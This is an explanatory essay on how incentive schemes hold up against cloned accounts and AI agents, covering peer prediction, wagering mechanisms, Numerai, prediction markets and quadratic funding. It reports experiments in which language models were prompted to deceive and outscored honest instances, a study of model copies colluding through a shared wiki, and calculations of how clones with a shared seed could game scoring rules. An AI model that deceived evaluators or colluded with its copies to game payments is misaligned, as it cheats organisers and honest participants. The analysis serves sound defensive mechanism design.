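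For the tests of deception, the researchers ran several instances of one model, either Llama-3.1-8B or one of two Gemma models. They prompted some instances to give helpful answers and others to give false but extremely convincing ones, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups.

Smaller experts often did better than larger ones. Judges that simply rated the answers did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends more on each witness than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, so a helpful statement improves the weak juror's predictions more and a misleading one harms them more.

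The pattern is not regular enough to rely on without testing. In the paper, an honest instance of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive instance of the same model on 79% of questions when the expert had 360 million parameters, on 44% (worse than a coin toss) when it had 3 billion, and on 74% when the expert was Qwen2.5-7B itself.

The method also works best where other checks are available. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Organisers can often check mathematical answers in other ways, and they need peer prediction most for questions they can't check.

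### When half the participants deceive

If most participants are honest, a scoring rule could appear to work just by rewarding answers that resemble the majority's. So Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and with participants from different model families. Weak experts still did better. The same was true for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without a prompt telling it to deceive.

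They then varied the number of deceivers among four instances of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive instance scored below the honest ones. When two or three instances were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones, so anyone using the scores to identify honest participants would have chosen the deceptive ones.

The result for two deceivers against two honest instances is more worrying, because it means an operator may not need a majority to profit from false answers. The deceivers can't have won by outnumbering the honest instances, so their answers must have been more useful to this expert for predicting the other answers.

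The same test went better with a 360-million-parameter expert. Honest instances scored higher than deceptive ones when one or two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have received if it had changed its behaviour while the other three stayed the same. In this comparison, honesty led to higher scores overall for every mix of participants, even with three deceivers.

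That comparison is appropriate for four separate participants, but an operator with three clones can switch all three at once. Changing one clone at a time doesn't show whether the operator would earn more in total from three deceptive clones than from three honest ones.

Qiu and colleagues write that their theorems do "not consider collusion among participants", and call the problem challenging. Their slides for a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* also mention collusion that includes the expert. The slides describe the suggested remedy, a large and diverse pool, as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. Clones make a pool larger without making it more diverse. One of the paper's theorems allows participants to have different beliefs, but it assumes those beliefs are drawn independently from one population, and a thousand clones amount to roughly one draw.

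### Copies that know the rule

The prompt for the deceptive instances in these tests asked for convincing falsehoods and did not mention the scoring rule, so the instances were not trying to earn a high score. They wrote their answers separately, with some randomness in the wording, and had no shared secret or agreement about which false answer to give. Any resemblance between their answers came from having the same model and prompt. The tests therefore cover similar instances that lie separately, but not an operator who submits the same answer many times or designs answers to suit the expert.

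Such an operator would have an easier task with free text than with yes-or-no questions. The expert has to predict the target's exact words, so clones can earn points from any unusual wording they share. Suppose the clones use a shared secret seed to choose ten odd words for each question and include them in their answers. If the expert gives each word a probability of 1 in 1,000 beforehand and 1 in 2 after reading the source's answer, the words add 10 × ln 500, or about 62 points, to each comparison between clones, while the largest entry in the law example was 24.3. The clones could add the words to true or false answers. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and a weak expert might miss the pattern.

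Copies may be able to collude without a plan from an operator. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies of a language model played a game in which they were forbidden to share quiz answers. They could still pass answers through a common wiki if they guessed the same page titles, and nobody told them that the other players were copies. Across five models, the average rate of collusion was 17% for pairs and 56% for groups of 128. Collusion depended on which titles a model's copies tended to choose and how often they posted, and more capable models did not collude more. In groups of 32 or more, players also followed what earlier copies had written. Groups that mixed models colluded less because each model's copies formed their own community. The game did not involve peer-prediction payments, but its results make it risky to assume that separately run copies will act independently.

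Other payment formulas for language models have a similar gap. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models with Kong's determinant rule and proves that a model earns the most by reporting honestly when its peer does too. The last section showed that clones with a shared seed can earn more than honest agents under that rule.

### Scoring written reviews

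This use of language models to score free text began with reviews written by people. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored a review by how well it helped a language model predict another review of the same paper or restaurant. To stop reviewers from earning points for writing in a similar style, they first had a model rewrite every review in a standard form. In a second version, the predicting model also read the paper's abstract, so a review that only restated the abstract added little to the prediction.

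The test used reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, written before reviewers commonly used AI. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the score by 2.9 points on average, and GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.0. The change for GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 20.5, so if the changes follow a bell curve, the GPT-4 review would outscore the human one about 44% of the time. Including the abstract reduces this to about 36%. A conference could use such scores to compare groups of reviewers, but they are too noisy for judging a single review.

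In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same score to compare models as reviewers, and tried to inflate it. Rewriting a review with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1, or padding it with meaningless sentences, did not significantly raise the score. All three changes raised the grades GPT-4o gave when it judged the reviews directly. Reviews that another model wrote from the abstract alone also got higher grades from GPT-4o, but their peer-prediction scores fell.

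Scoring reviews in a standard form helps against a reviewer who pads a weak report, but it also lets clones disguise themselves with little loss of score. An operator can reword one review for every account, and standardising removes the differences before scoring, so the disguised copies help predict each other almost as well as exact copies would. Standardising would probably remove the ten strange words from the earlier example, but clones could share an unusual criticism of the paper under review instead.

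In both studies, the reviews used for comparison came from people. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. Lu and colleagues leave malicious strategies to future work.

### Subtracting what the model already knows

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies labelling jobs in which some workers paste in a language model's answers. The company paying for the labels first asks a language model to label the same items. It then applies correlated agreement, which rewards agreement on the same question and penalises agreement across different ones, but compares only questions to which the model gave the same label.

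Suppose the job is to find toxic comments. Workers who copy the model answer "toxic" for every comment that the model calls toxic. Among these comments, they agree as often across different comments as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Workers who read the comments will disagree with the model about some of them, and they earn points when they disagree with it about the same ones.

Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied a language model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. In a dataset where people chose the better of two AI responses, a real worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time on average under the new rule, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement and 68% under Dawid and Skene's method. In the worst tenth of the trials, the two older methods did worse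 than chance. For labels of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, ordinary correlated agreement worked well, and the new rule added only one or two percentage points.

The subtraction is incomplete because a model's answers vary from run to run. On the dataset of AI responses, after allowing for a third set of GPT-4 answers, two other GPT-4 sets were still more closely related than two people's answers (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure). Workers who copied GPT-4 would therefore earn more than honest ones before they made up half of the crowd, though the simulations stopped at 20%. Subtraction also works less well if the company uses a different model from the one the workers copied. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring workers against each likely model and keeping the lowest score.

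An operator with a secret seed can avoid the defence, because the company can't obtain the signal it would need to subtract. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever copied answers stay related in a way the company's own sample misses, honest reporting is not the strategy that pays the most in some situations. They also sketch a version for written reviews. A model converts each review into 19 scores, and the company removes whatever the review has in common with an AI-written one before comparing it with other reviews.

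The method assumes that people have information the model lacks. In a pool made up entirely of AI agents, an honest agent that only repeats its base model's answer would earn little, just like a clone. That may be acceptable to a company that can query the model directly, and it gives agents a reason to look for information elsewhere. But two agents that read the same news article could still earn money for the information they have in common, because the company's sample of the model's answers would not reflect the article.

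## Forecasts backed by money: wagering mechanisms and Numerai

Forecasts are easier to score than the uncheckable questions peer prediction is designed for, because the outcome, such as whether a company defaults, eventually becomes known. Organisers can then pay participants by a proper scoring rule, under which participants maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe, whatever anyone else reports. But if organisers pay every account for its score, an operator with ten accounts can submit the same forecast from each and be paid ten times. Wagering mechanisms avoid this by paying in proportion to the money at risk, so an operator gains nothing by opening more accounts without staking more money.

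### The weighted-score rule

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed a rule of this kind. Each participant submits a forecast and a stake, and all the stakes go into one pot. After the outcome, each participant receives

stake × (1 + own score − stake-weighted average score)

The score can come from any proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no event, a common choice is the Brier score in the form 1 − (x − p)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average includes every participant's score, weighted by stake. Forecasters who score above the average win money from those who score below it. The payouts always add up to the pot, so the contest needs no sponsor. Nobody can lose more than their stake.

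Suppose one participant stakes 10 dollars on a forecast of 0.8, and another stakes 30 dollars on 0.5.

| Forecast | Stake | Score if it happens | Payout if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Payout if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 11.575 | 0.36 | 7.075 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.75 | 28.425 | 0.75 | 32.925 |

If the event happens, the average score is (10 × 0.96 + 30 × 0.75) / 40 = 0.8025, and the first participant receives 10 × (1 + 0.96 − 0.8025) = 11.575 dollars. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 expects an average profit of 0.8 × 1.575 − 0.2 × 2.925, or about 68 cents.

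Lambert and colleagues call a mechanism sybilproof if accounts with the same forecast can merge, split or move stakes among themselves without changing their combined payout or anyone else's. The proof takes two lines:

1. Accounts with the same forecast have the same score s, so they affect the average A only through their total stake M, and splitting M leaves A unchanged.
2. Together they receive M × (1 + s − A), exactly what one account with stake M would receive, and everyone else's payout depends only on A and on their own stake and score.

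If the first participant opens ten accounts with a dollar in each, every account receives 1.1575 dollars, and the total is again 11.575.

An older rule lacked this property. It had all forecasters play for equal amounts and paid each one their own score minus the average score of the others. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) notes that this rule encourages pseudonyms. A good forecaster facing three rivals could enter under ten names and receive ten payments, each a quarter of the original one, and so earn 2.5 times as much. The paper also proves that the weighted-score rule with the Brier score is essentially the only sybilproof wagering rule that treats all participants alike, rewards accuracy and depends only on the relative sizes of the stakes.

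### Disguised and coordinated clones

The definition covers accounts with the same forecast, but an operator could also give each clone a different one. If the clones stake M in total and everyone else stakes V, the formula simplifies to a combined profit of

M × V / (M + V) × (clones' average score − others' average score)

where both averages weight accounts by stake. A clone's expected score is highest when it reports what the operator really believes, so varying the forecasts can only lower the clones' average. If the operator in the example puts 5 dollars on 0.7 and 5 on 0.9 instead of 10 on 0.8, the expected profit falls from 67.5 cents to 60. Disguise is cheap, but it never pays.

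Secret seeds were profitable under peer prediction but do worse here, because agreement between clones only moves money between the operator's own accounts. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and the seed makes all the clones report 0.9. If the clones stake 10 dollars in total and other participants stake 30 dollars on 0.5, the clones lose an average of 1.20 dollars.

### What the guarantee leaves out

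The guarantee covers payouts but not influence over the pooled forecast. In the opening example of 20 honest forecasters at 0.3 and 21 clones at 0.9, counting accounts gave an average of 0.61. Now suppose each honest forecaster stakes 10 dollars, and the operator spreads a single 10-dollar stake over the 21 clones. Weighting by stake gives an average of 0.33, the same as if the operator had used one account. (Quadratic funding, a way of matching donations, deliberately gives many small contributors more weight than one large one, which makes splitting attractive.)

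An operator who wants the average at 0.61 has to stake 210 dollars. If the honest forecasters are right about the 30% chance, the operator loses 37 dollars to them on average. That would deter someone who wants to make money from the contest, but it is a small expense for someone who has a larger bet elsewhere or wants a newspaper to report the forecast.

Honest copies keep their full weight. If 21 strangers each stake 10 dollars of their own money on a forecast of 0.9 that they got from the same model, the average is again 0.61. The rule pays for accuracy relative to the pool, whether or not a forecast adds anything new, so staking money does not raise the effective number of reports.

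Rules that apply per account undo the result. Organisers might limit stakes to 10 dollars per account to stop rich participants from dominating, but an operator with 21 accounts can still stake 210 dollars. A joining bonus of one dollar pays that operator 21 dollars for nothing. Prizes for the best account are worse, because clones can divide the possible answers between them. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 accounts can enter every combination, so one will get all ten right. Lambert and colleagues also argue in the 2014 paper that a contest in which nobody can lose money rewards uninformed participants and encourages Sybils.

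The proof that honesty pays also assumes that participants hold fixed beliefs and don't learn from each other's bets. Lambert and colleagues found that if they do learn, the rule gives them a slight incentive to report forecasts that differ from their beliefs, though this incentive weakens as each participant's share of the money shrinks. Everyone must also be able to observe the event's outcome within a reasonable time, which rules out a question about the year 2100.

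### Profit without knowledge

*Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) identifies another weakness of the weighted-score rule. A participant who knows nothing about the event can make a guaranteed profit whenever the others disagree.

Suppose two participants stake 20 dollars each, one on 0.4 and the other on 0.8. A third stakes 10 dollars on their average, 0.6. If the event happens, the third scores 0.84 and the other two average 0.80. If it doesn't, the third scores 0.64 and the others average 0.60. The third participant is 0.04 ahead either way and earns 10 × 40/50 × 0.04 = 0.32 dollars. Any forecast between about 0.553 and 0.632 would also earn a profit either way. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, a forecast in the middle scores higher than the two on either side do on average.

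The third participant has to know roughly what the others will say, and Chen and colleagues point out that people don't know this when everyone submits at once. AI agents may be more predictable. If most participants run on a few public models, an operator can ask those models the question first and bet on the average of their answers.

Groups can use the same effect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Chun and Shachter, who showed that forecasters with different beliefs can earn more by agreeing on one forecast. If the participants at 0.4 and 0.8 both report 0.6, their average score rises by 0.04 whatever happens. Separate operators can gain from this, but a single operator whose clones share one belief can't. The organisers see two identical forecasts and can't tell that the participants disagreed.

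Chen and colleagues fix this by comparing a participant's score with the score of the others' pooled forecast instead of with the average of their scores. In the example, the pooled forecast is 0.6, so copying it earns nothing, and the organisers keep 53 cents whether or not the event happens. The drawback is that one participant's improvement can now benefit another. If three people with equal stakes say 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the middle person matches the pool of the other two and expects no profit. If the first person then moves from 0.1 to 0.4, that pool becomes 0.55, and the middle person expects a profit.

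Chen and colleagues proved that a family of these rules is sybilproof in the sense that splitting never raises an operator's expected profit. Splitting can also lower that profit, as it does for the operator with 10 dollars on 0.8 against 30 dollars on 0.5. Under the Brier score and a stake-weighted pool, the operator's expected profit is 67.5 cents with one account, as before. With ten accounts of a dollar each, it falls to 52 cents, because each clone competes against a pool that contains nine copies of itself. Ten strangers who rely on the same model would lose the same amount of expected profit, which gives them a modest reason to look for a different source.

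### WALLA: language models that choose their own stakes

The weighted-score rule says little about how large a stake should be. A participant who expects to beat the average should stake as much as possible, and one who doesn't should stake nothing. For an aggregator that uses stakes as weights, this is crude information. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a rule called WALLA to get more out of the stakes. A participant's profit is

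stake × (own score − others' score − c × stake)

The others' score leaves out the participant's own forecast, and the organisers choose the constant c. Because the charge grows with the square of the stake, expected profit is highest when the stake equals the participant's expected advantage divided by 2c. If c is 0.5, a participant who expects to beat the others by 0.2 should stake 0.2, for an expected profit of 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02. A participant who expects to do worse than the others should stake nothing, which removes their forecast from the pooled forecast.

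Honest forecasting is the best strategy under WALLA even if participants learn from others and choose their stakes badly. However, payouts no longer always equal the total staked, so a sponsor may have to add money. With the settings in the experiments, the sponsor loses at most 0.5 per question, however many participants there are. One version of the rule, WALLA I, compares a model's score with the average of the others' scores and allows the guaranteed profit that Chen and colleagues found. The other, WALLA II, compares it with the score of the others' pooled forecast. This prevents that profit but shares a drawback with Chen and colleagues' rule, because one participant's better forecast can raise another's earnings.

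Luo and colleagues tested the rule on small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did not change the models' forecasts. For each model, they trained a small network that chose the stake based on the model's internal state and past payouts.

In one test close to the problem of clones, all the participants were copies of one medical model. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the research abstract containing the answer. Alone, the model answered 87.6% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. A plain average of four copies was right on 71.7% of questions, and an average of eight on 67.2%, because the uninformed copies diluted the informed one. WALLA I was right on 87.0% with four copies and 87.1% with eight, because the copies had learned to stake almost nothing when they had no abstract.

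The results were less impressive elsewhere. With four different models and no extra documents, WALLA I scored 81.2% on a set of medical exam questions, better than the best single model (79.8%) and the plain average (76.5%). On a broader set of questions, it scored 86.8%, slightly below the best single model's 87.2%. All four models also lost money on average on the broader set, so real operators might not keep taking part. Luo and colleagues conclude that WALLA matches centralised methods, which have access to every model's internals. That is fair for most of the question-answering tests, but not for an invented forecasting task with twelve copies. There, WALLA I's error was 12.6 on the paper's scale, compared with 48.7 for the plain average and 1.8 for stacked generalisation, the best-known centralised method.

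No two models in these tests belonged to the same operator, and the main text of the paper does not claim that WALLA is sybilproof. Under its formula it isn't, because a charge on the square of the stake is lower for ten small stakes than for one large stake of the same total. Suppose the other participants stake 1 in total and an operator expects to beat them by 0.2.

| | Total stake | Share of the pool | Expected profit |
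|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 0.20 | 17% | 0.020 |
| Ten clones of one operator, WALLA I | 0.73 | 42% | 0.061 |
| Ten clones of one operator, WALLA II | 0.44 | 31% | 0.035 |

The calculation assumes that the other participants don't react. The operator gains money and influence in either version, though less in WALLA II, where the clones weaken each other more. The sponsor's loss is still capped, so much of the extra profit would have to come from the other participants.

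WALLA I partly discounts honest copies of a model. If ten strangers ran the same model and each chose the best stake for themselves, they would each stake about 0.10. Their total would be five times the stake of a single account, compared with ten times under a rule that ignored duplication. Organisers could remove the operator's gain by applying the charge to each operator's total stake, but they would have to know which accounts belong to the same operator.

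### How Numerai pools models by stake

Numerai, a hedge fund, has run a large contest of this kind for years. It gives outsiders disguised stock-market data and trades on a combination of the predictions they send back. Participants can stake NMR, Numerai's own cryptocurrency, on their models. Numerai's *Definitions* describe the combination, the Stake-Weighted Meta Model, as an average of the submissions weighted by stake.

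According to Numerai's *Staking*, anyone can submit predictions for free and build a record, but a model without a stake has no weight in the Meta Model. A stake must be at least 0.1 NMR per round and stays locked until the round ends. Since up to 64 rounds overlap, someone with 64 NMR can put 1 NMR on each. Numerai adds new NMR if the model does well and burns some or all of the stake if it does badly, destroying the tokens so that nobody receives them.

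Numerai argues for stakes because random or hostile submissions sometimes score well by luck, and people who risk their own money are probably trying to be right. An operator could submit a thousand random models for free and pick those with the best records. But a lucky record gets no weight until the operator stakes money on it, and there is no reason to expect random predictions to keep winning. Participants may stake only on their own models. In Numerai's *FAQ in Office Hours*, an older community document, the founder Richard Craib explains that outsiders would only be betting on what they saw on a leaderboard, which would give the fund very little information.

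The current formula applies to rounds from 6 November 2026 onwards:

payout = stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC)

Numerai measures both NCORR and NMMC over 60 days. NCORR is the correlation between a model's predictions and the stocks' later performance, after Numerai removes the effects of certain common factors. NMMC measures what the model adds to the Meta Model, with the same factors removed. A participant can gain at most 200% of the stake and lose at most 100%.

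NMMC is a newer version of a score that Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* sets out step by step. Numerai ranks the stocks by the model's predictions and fits the ranks to a bell curve, then does the same for the Meta Model. Next, it subtracts from the model's predictions everything that the Meta Model already explains. If p is the model's list of predictions and m is the Meta Model's, the remainder is

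p − m × (p·m) / (m·m)

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. The contribution is the covariance between this remainder and the stocks' actual results, a measure of how far the two move together.

The Lambert rule pays a participant for being accurate, even if everyone else gave the same forecast, whereas contribution scores pay for accuracy that the pool lacks. Numerai moved toward contribution scores because it had been paying for models that didn't help. According to Numerai's *changing scoring payouts again to mmc only*, from an earlier stage of this move, participants could earn NMR even though they hurt the fund's performance and did far worse than Numerai's own benchmark models.

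### What clones earn at Numerai

An exact copy of the Meta Model has p equal to m, so its remainder and its contribution are both zero. It still earns the first term of the formula. If NCORR is 0.02, the copy earns 8 × 0.02, or 16% of its stake. An original model with the same NCORR and an NMMC of 0.005 earns 16% + 16% = 32%. In this example, the copy earns half as much as the original model, which is still more than the copy is worth to the fund.

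If the operator splits the 100 NMR equally among ten clones of the original model, each clone stakes 10 NMR and earns 3.2, for the same total of 32 as one account. The Meta Model doesn't change either, because it depends only on the total stake behind each set of predictions. In a Numerai forum thread, *Impact of submitting identical predictions on MMC*, a participant asked whether one model with a stake of 100 would score differently from five identical ones with 20 each. The reply was "exact same all around". That was under older rules, but the answer still holds.

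But if the clones bring new money, a second copy earns nearly as much as the first, because Numerai compares each model with the whole pool and doesn't check whether another account has already made the same contribution. This holds until the copies make up so much of the pool that they mostly resemble it. The table shows this for a pool of 1,000 NMR in which the other models are as accurate as the original and unrelated to it.

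| Stake on the original model and its clones | Contribution score | Payout rate | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 NMR | 0.0049 | 32% | 3.2 NMR |
| 100 NMR | 0.0044 | 30% | 30 NMR |
| 300 NMR | 0.0024 | 24% | 71 NMR |
| 500 NMR | 0 | 16% | 80 NMR |

These figures treat the pool as a simple average, ignore small effects of the ranking step, and apply to honest copies. In another forum thread, *What's the value of similar or low performance models?*, someone asked what would happen if 100 people copied a good public model, since the fund would then pay 100 times for no added value. One reply said that extra stake on a model shows confidence in it, and that stakes on models that perform badly are burned. That is partly true, but if all 100 people looked at the same track record, their confidence is close to one opinion. Numerai bears the cost of the duplicates because it funds the payouts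 itself instead of taking them from the losers.

Numerai could reduce that cost by basing payouts partly on how closely submissions correlate. It already calculates the correlation between every pair of submissions, but the payout formula doesn't use it. Using it would give operators a reason to disguise their copies, and people who independently arrived at similar models would lose money.

Clones that make opposite predictions may do better than clones that agree, because Numerai limits losses on each account separately. Reversing a model's predictions reverses both of its scores, so two accounts with equal stakes and opposite predictions normally cancel out. But if the payout formula gives one account +150% and the other −150%, Numerai burns only 100% of the losing stake. With 10 NMR on each account, the operator gains 15, loses 10 and nets 5. As long as Numerai pays gains in full, the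 pair can't lose, and it profits whenever the result exceeds 100% in either direction. This may be rare, since it would take scores about three times as high as in the example, and Numerai could easily spot an exact mirror image. Before November 2026, Numerai also capped gains at 100%, so the pair would have earned nothing.

Another new rule works against fresh accounts. Numerai planned to cut positive payouts, from 14 November 2026, for models with high churn, meaning predictions that change a lot between rounds. It treats a model with no history as having the maximum churn of 1.0, so a new clone would keep only about 0.025% of any gain while risking the same loss. This may delay clones only briefly, because Numerai gave certain models just six rounds, or about a week, to build up a history before the rule took effect.

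*The Un-Meta Model*, an older forum post critical of stake weighting, rejected the argument that stakes are needed against Sybils and proposed prizes for the best model at each level of stake. A commenter worried that the fund would end up trading on the predictions of 20 heavily staked models that might not be the best. The worry is reasonable, since a large stake can reflect wealth rather than skill. But prizes for the top model would bring back the problem of the 1,024 accounts, because an operator could enter many different models and collect on whichever happened to win.

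In rounds before 18 February 2025, Numerai's cryptocurrency contest gave accounts equal weight, though only when measuring contributions. It compared models with a plain average of all submissions that had at least 1 NMR staked on them. Suppose ten honest participants with one account each staked 100 NMR apiece, and an operator spread another 100 NMR over 100 accounts. The operator's submissions would have made up 91% of that average, so the operator would have largely decided what counted as original. Numerai has since weighted the average by stake, which would reduce the operator's share to 9%.

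### Prices and trading volume

Prediction markets also weight opinions by money, but through trade. On a site such as Polymarket, people buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. An operator who divides an order among ten accounts buys the same contracts at the same prices, so splitting the order doesn't change the forecast.

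Someone with more than one account can greatly inflate trading volume, which people often read as a sign of how much thought and money stands behind a price. In wash trading, two accounts with the same owner might sell 1,000 contracts back and forth at 60 cents. After a hundred trades, they have added 60,000 dollars to the volume. The owner still has the same contracts, has paid only the fees, if there are any, and has taken no risk on the event. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of the trading on Polymarket was artificial in this way. They inferred the figure from trading patterns, since outsiders can't see who owns each account, but even half that share would make volume a poor guide to how many people had considered a question.

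A false price costs more to maintain than false trading volume, because traders can make money by correcting the price but not by correcting the volume. If a contract is worth 60 cents and an operator wants to keep its price at 75, the operator has to keep buying from everyone willing to sell at 75, and loses an average of 15 cents on each contract. After 10,000 contracts, the operator's expected loss is 1,500 dollars, which is the sellers' expected profit.

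The protection is weak in a market with few traders, where a small order can move the price and nobody may bother to move it back. It is also hard to tell from a price how many independent judgments lie behind it. Lambert and colleagues note that an informed trader may not have enough money to move the market, and that someone who agrees with the current price has no reason to trade. If hundreds of agents running on the same model read the same article and buy, the price rises as though each had learned something new. A trader who notices can profit by betting against them, but needs separate information and enough money to outweigh theirs.

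## Votes and matching funds when accounts are free: Gitcoin

Weighting forecasts by money removes the reward for opening a second account. Elections can't use that protection because they count people. Some grant programmes have the same problem because they give a project more money when more people support it.

### Voting rules that ignore extra names

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under several names. Majority voting fails this test because 21 clones can overturn a 60 to 40 vote. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the rules that pass when extra names are free, treat all voters and all options alike, and never give anyone a reason to abstain. With two options, the best such rule chooses the option everyone voted for if the vote is unanimous and otherwise flips a coin.

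Suppose 100 people vote for A and one votes for B. The B voter could cast 99 more votes to force a tie, which gives B a 50% chance under any rule that treats the options alike. To remove the incentive to do this, the rule must already give B a 50% chance when the vote is 100 to 1. With more than two options, the rule draws two at random and chooses between them in the same way, so an option that everybody ranks first can lose if it isn't drawn.

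Conitzer's requirement covers extra votes of any kind, including those from clones that vote in different ways. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) also defines a weaker version, which covers only extra votes identical to the voter's own.

### When extra names cost something

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let everyone vote once for free and charge c for each extra vote. They measure c as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If A leads B and both have at least one vote, the best rule chooses A with probability

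min(1, ½ + c × (A's votes − B's votes))

A tie gives each side a 50% chance of winning. Each extra vote can raise a side's chance by at most c, because a larger increase would make the vote worth buying. With c at 0.15, a 3 to 2 lead wins 65% of the time, and a lead of four votes always wins. In the 60 to 40 election, the operator's 21 clones would cost 3.15 times the value of winning and give only a 65% chance of winning.

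Wagman and Conitzer proved that as the number of voters grows, this rule almost always picks the option an honest majority vote would have picked, because very close results become rare. They extended the approach to arbitrary costs in Wagman and Conitzer (2014).

The result depends on the price of a name relative to what the most interested voter stands to gain. If a name costs 10 cents and an operator could make a million dollars from the outcome, c is one ten-millionth. A side would then need to lead by five million votes to be certain of winning.

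Groups of voters can also gain by sharing the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote stands at 2 to 2 and c, the cost of an extra vote, is 0.15. If A's two supporters each buy one, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups, but votes barely affect its outcome. With the same c, a 600 to 400 majority would win only 56% of the time.

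Prizes have a similar weakness. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) considers a reward of 10 divided equally among all identities, each of which costs 0.1. Against three other identities, a participant earns 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. Earnings peak at about 6.8, with 14 identities. A second identity increases earnings unless each identity costs at least 1.5.

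Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose shrinking the total reward as more identities join. In this example, halving each share whenever somebody joined would be enough, since two identities would together earn what one did. But ten honest participants would then receive about 0.2 of the 10 between them.

A large crowd doesn't remove the problem by itself. In *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, Nag (2025) proved for one kind of market that false reports stop being profitable as the market grows only if every operator's share of the identities shrinks towards zero. An operator can keep that share constant by adding clones as the market grows.

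### Quadratic funding

People tend to give too little to things that everyone can use for free, such as open-source software. Each donor pays the full cost of a gift and receives only a small part of the benefit. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed quadratic funding to correct this. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

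A sponsor's matching pool pays the difference between this amount and the donations themselves.

If 100 people give a dollar each, the project gets 100² = 10,000 dollars. One more dollar from any of them would add about 100 dollars to its funding, so each donor keeps giving until another 100 dollars for the project is worth only one dollar to them. At that point, an extra dollar of funding is worth one cent to each of the 100 donors, or one dollar in total, which is what it costs. Buterin and colleagues proved that quadratic funding reaches this ideal level if donors are selfish and organisers can tell them apart.

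If a project's only donor gives 100 dollars, the project receives 100 dollars and no match. If the same donor splits the money evenly over 100 accounts, the project receives 10,000 dollars, of which 9,900 comes from the matching pool. The donor may also own the project. Splitting a donation evenly over n accounts multiplies the project's funding by n.

A smaller match doesn't prevent this. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, one person posing as 20 doubles their money even though the sponsor pays only a tenth of the quadratic amount. They write that quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground" without control over such fraud.

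Buterin and colleagues are less worried about conspiracies among real people, because each member has a reason to cheat the others. In the same example, 100 conspirators each put in 1,000 dollars and receive 10,000. A member who secretly contributes nothing still receives 9,801, which leaves them 801 dollars better off than if they had contributed. This incentive is missing when one operator runs all the accounts as clones, since the operator pays every contribution and collects all the money.

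Charging for accounts helps, but the price has to grow with the attacker's budget. Suppose an operator has 1,000 dollars and each account costs one dollar to set up. The best plan is to spend half the money on accounts and donate the other half through them. With 500 accounts giving a dollar each, the project gets 250,000 dollars if the pool is big enough. At 100 dollars per account, the operator can still turn 1,000 dollars into 2,500. The profit disappears only when an account costs 250 dollars, or 25,000 dollars if the operator has 100,000.

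### Fake donors at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has been the main user of quadratic funding. It runs rounds with a fixed pool, usually between 50,000 and 200,000 dollars, and scales all the matches to fit. The pool limits how much fake donors can collect, but any match they get reduces the money for other projects. Suppose ten honest projects each have 100 donors giving a dollar. If an operator enters an eleventh project and uses 100 fake donors to give it a dollar each, the operator donates 100 dollars and gets the same match as the other projects, about 9,090 dollars from a pool of 100,000.

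Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* covers five rounds, the last in September 2022. Gitcoin "squelched" suspicious accounts, meaning it cancelled the match on their donations.

| Round | Donors | Share of donors squelched | Their share of donations | Their share of the money donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 5.1% | 6.6% | – |
| 12 | 27,260 | 29.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
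| 14 | 44,736 | 35.9% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| 15 | 39,758 | 23.1% | 33.5% | 17.2% |

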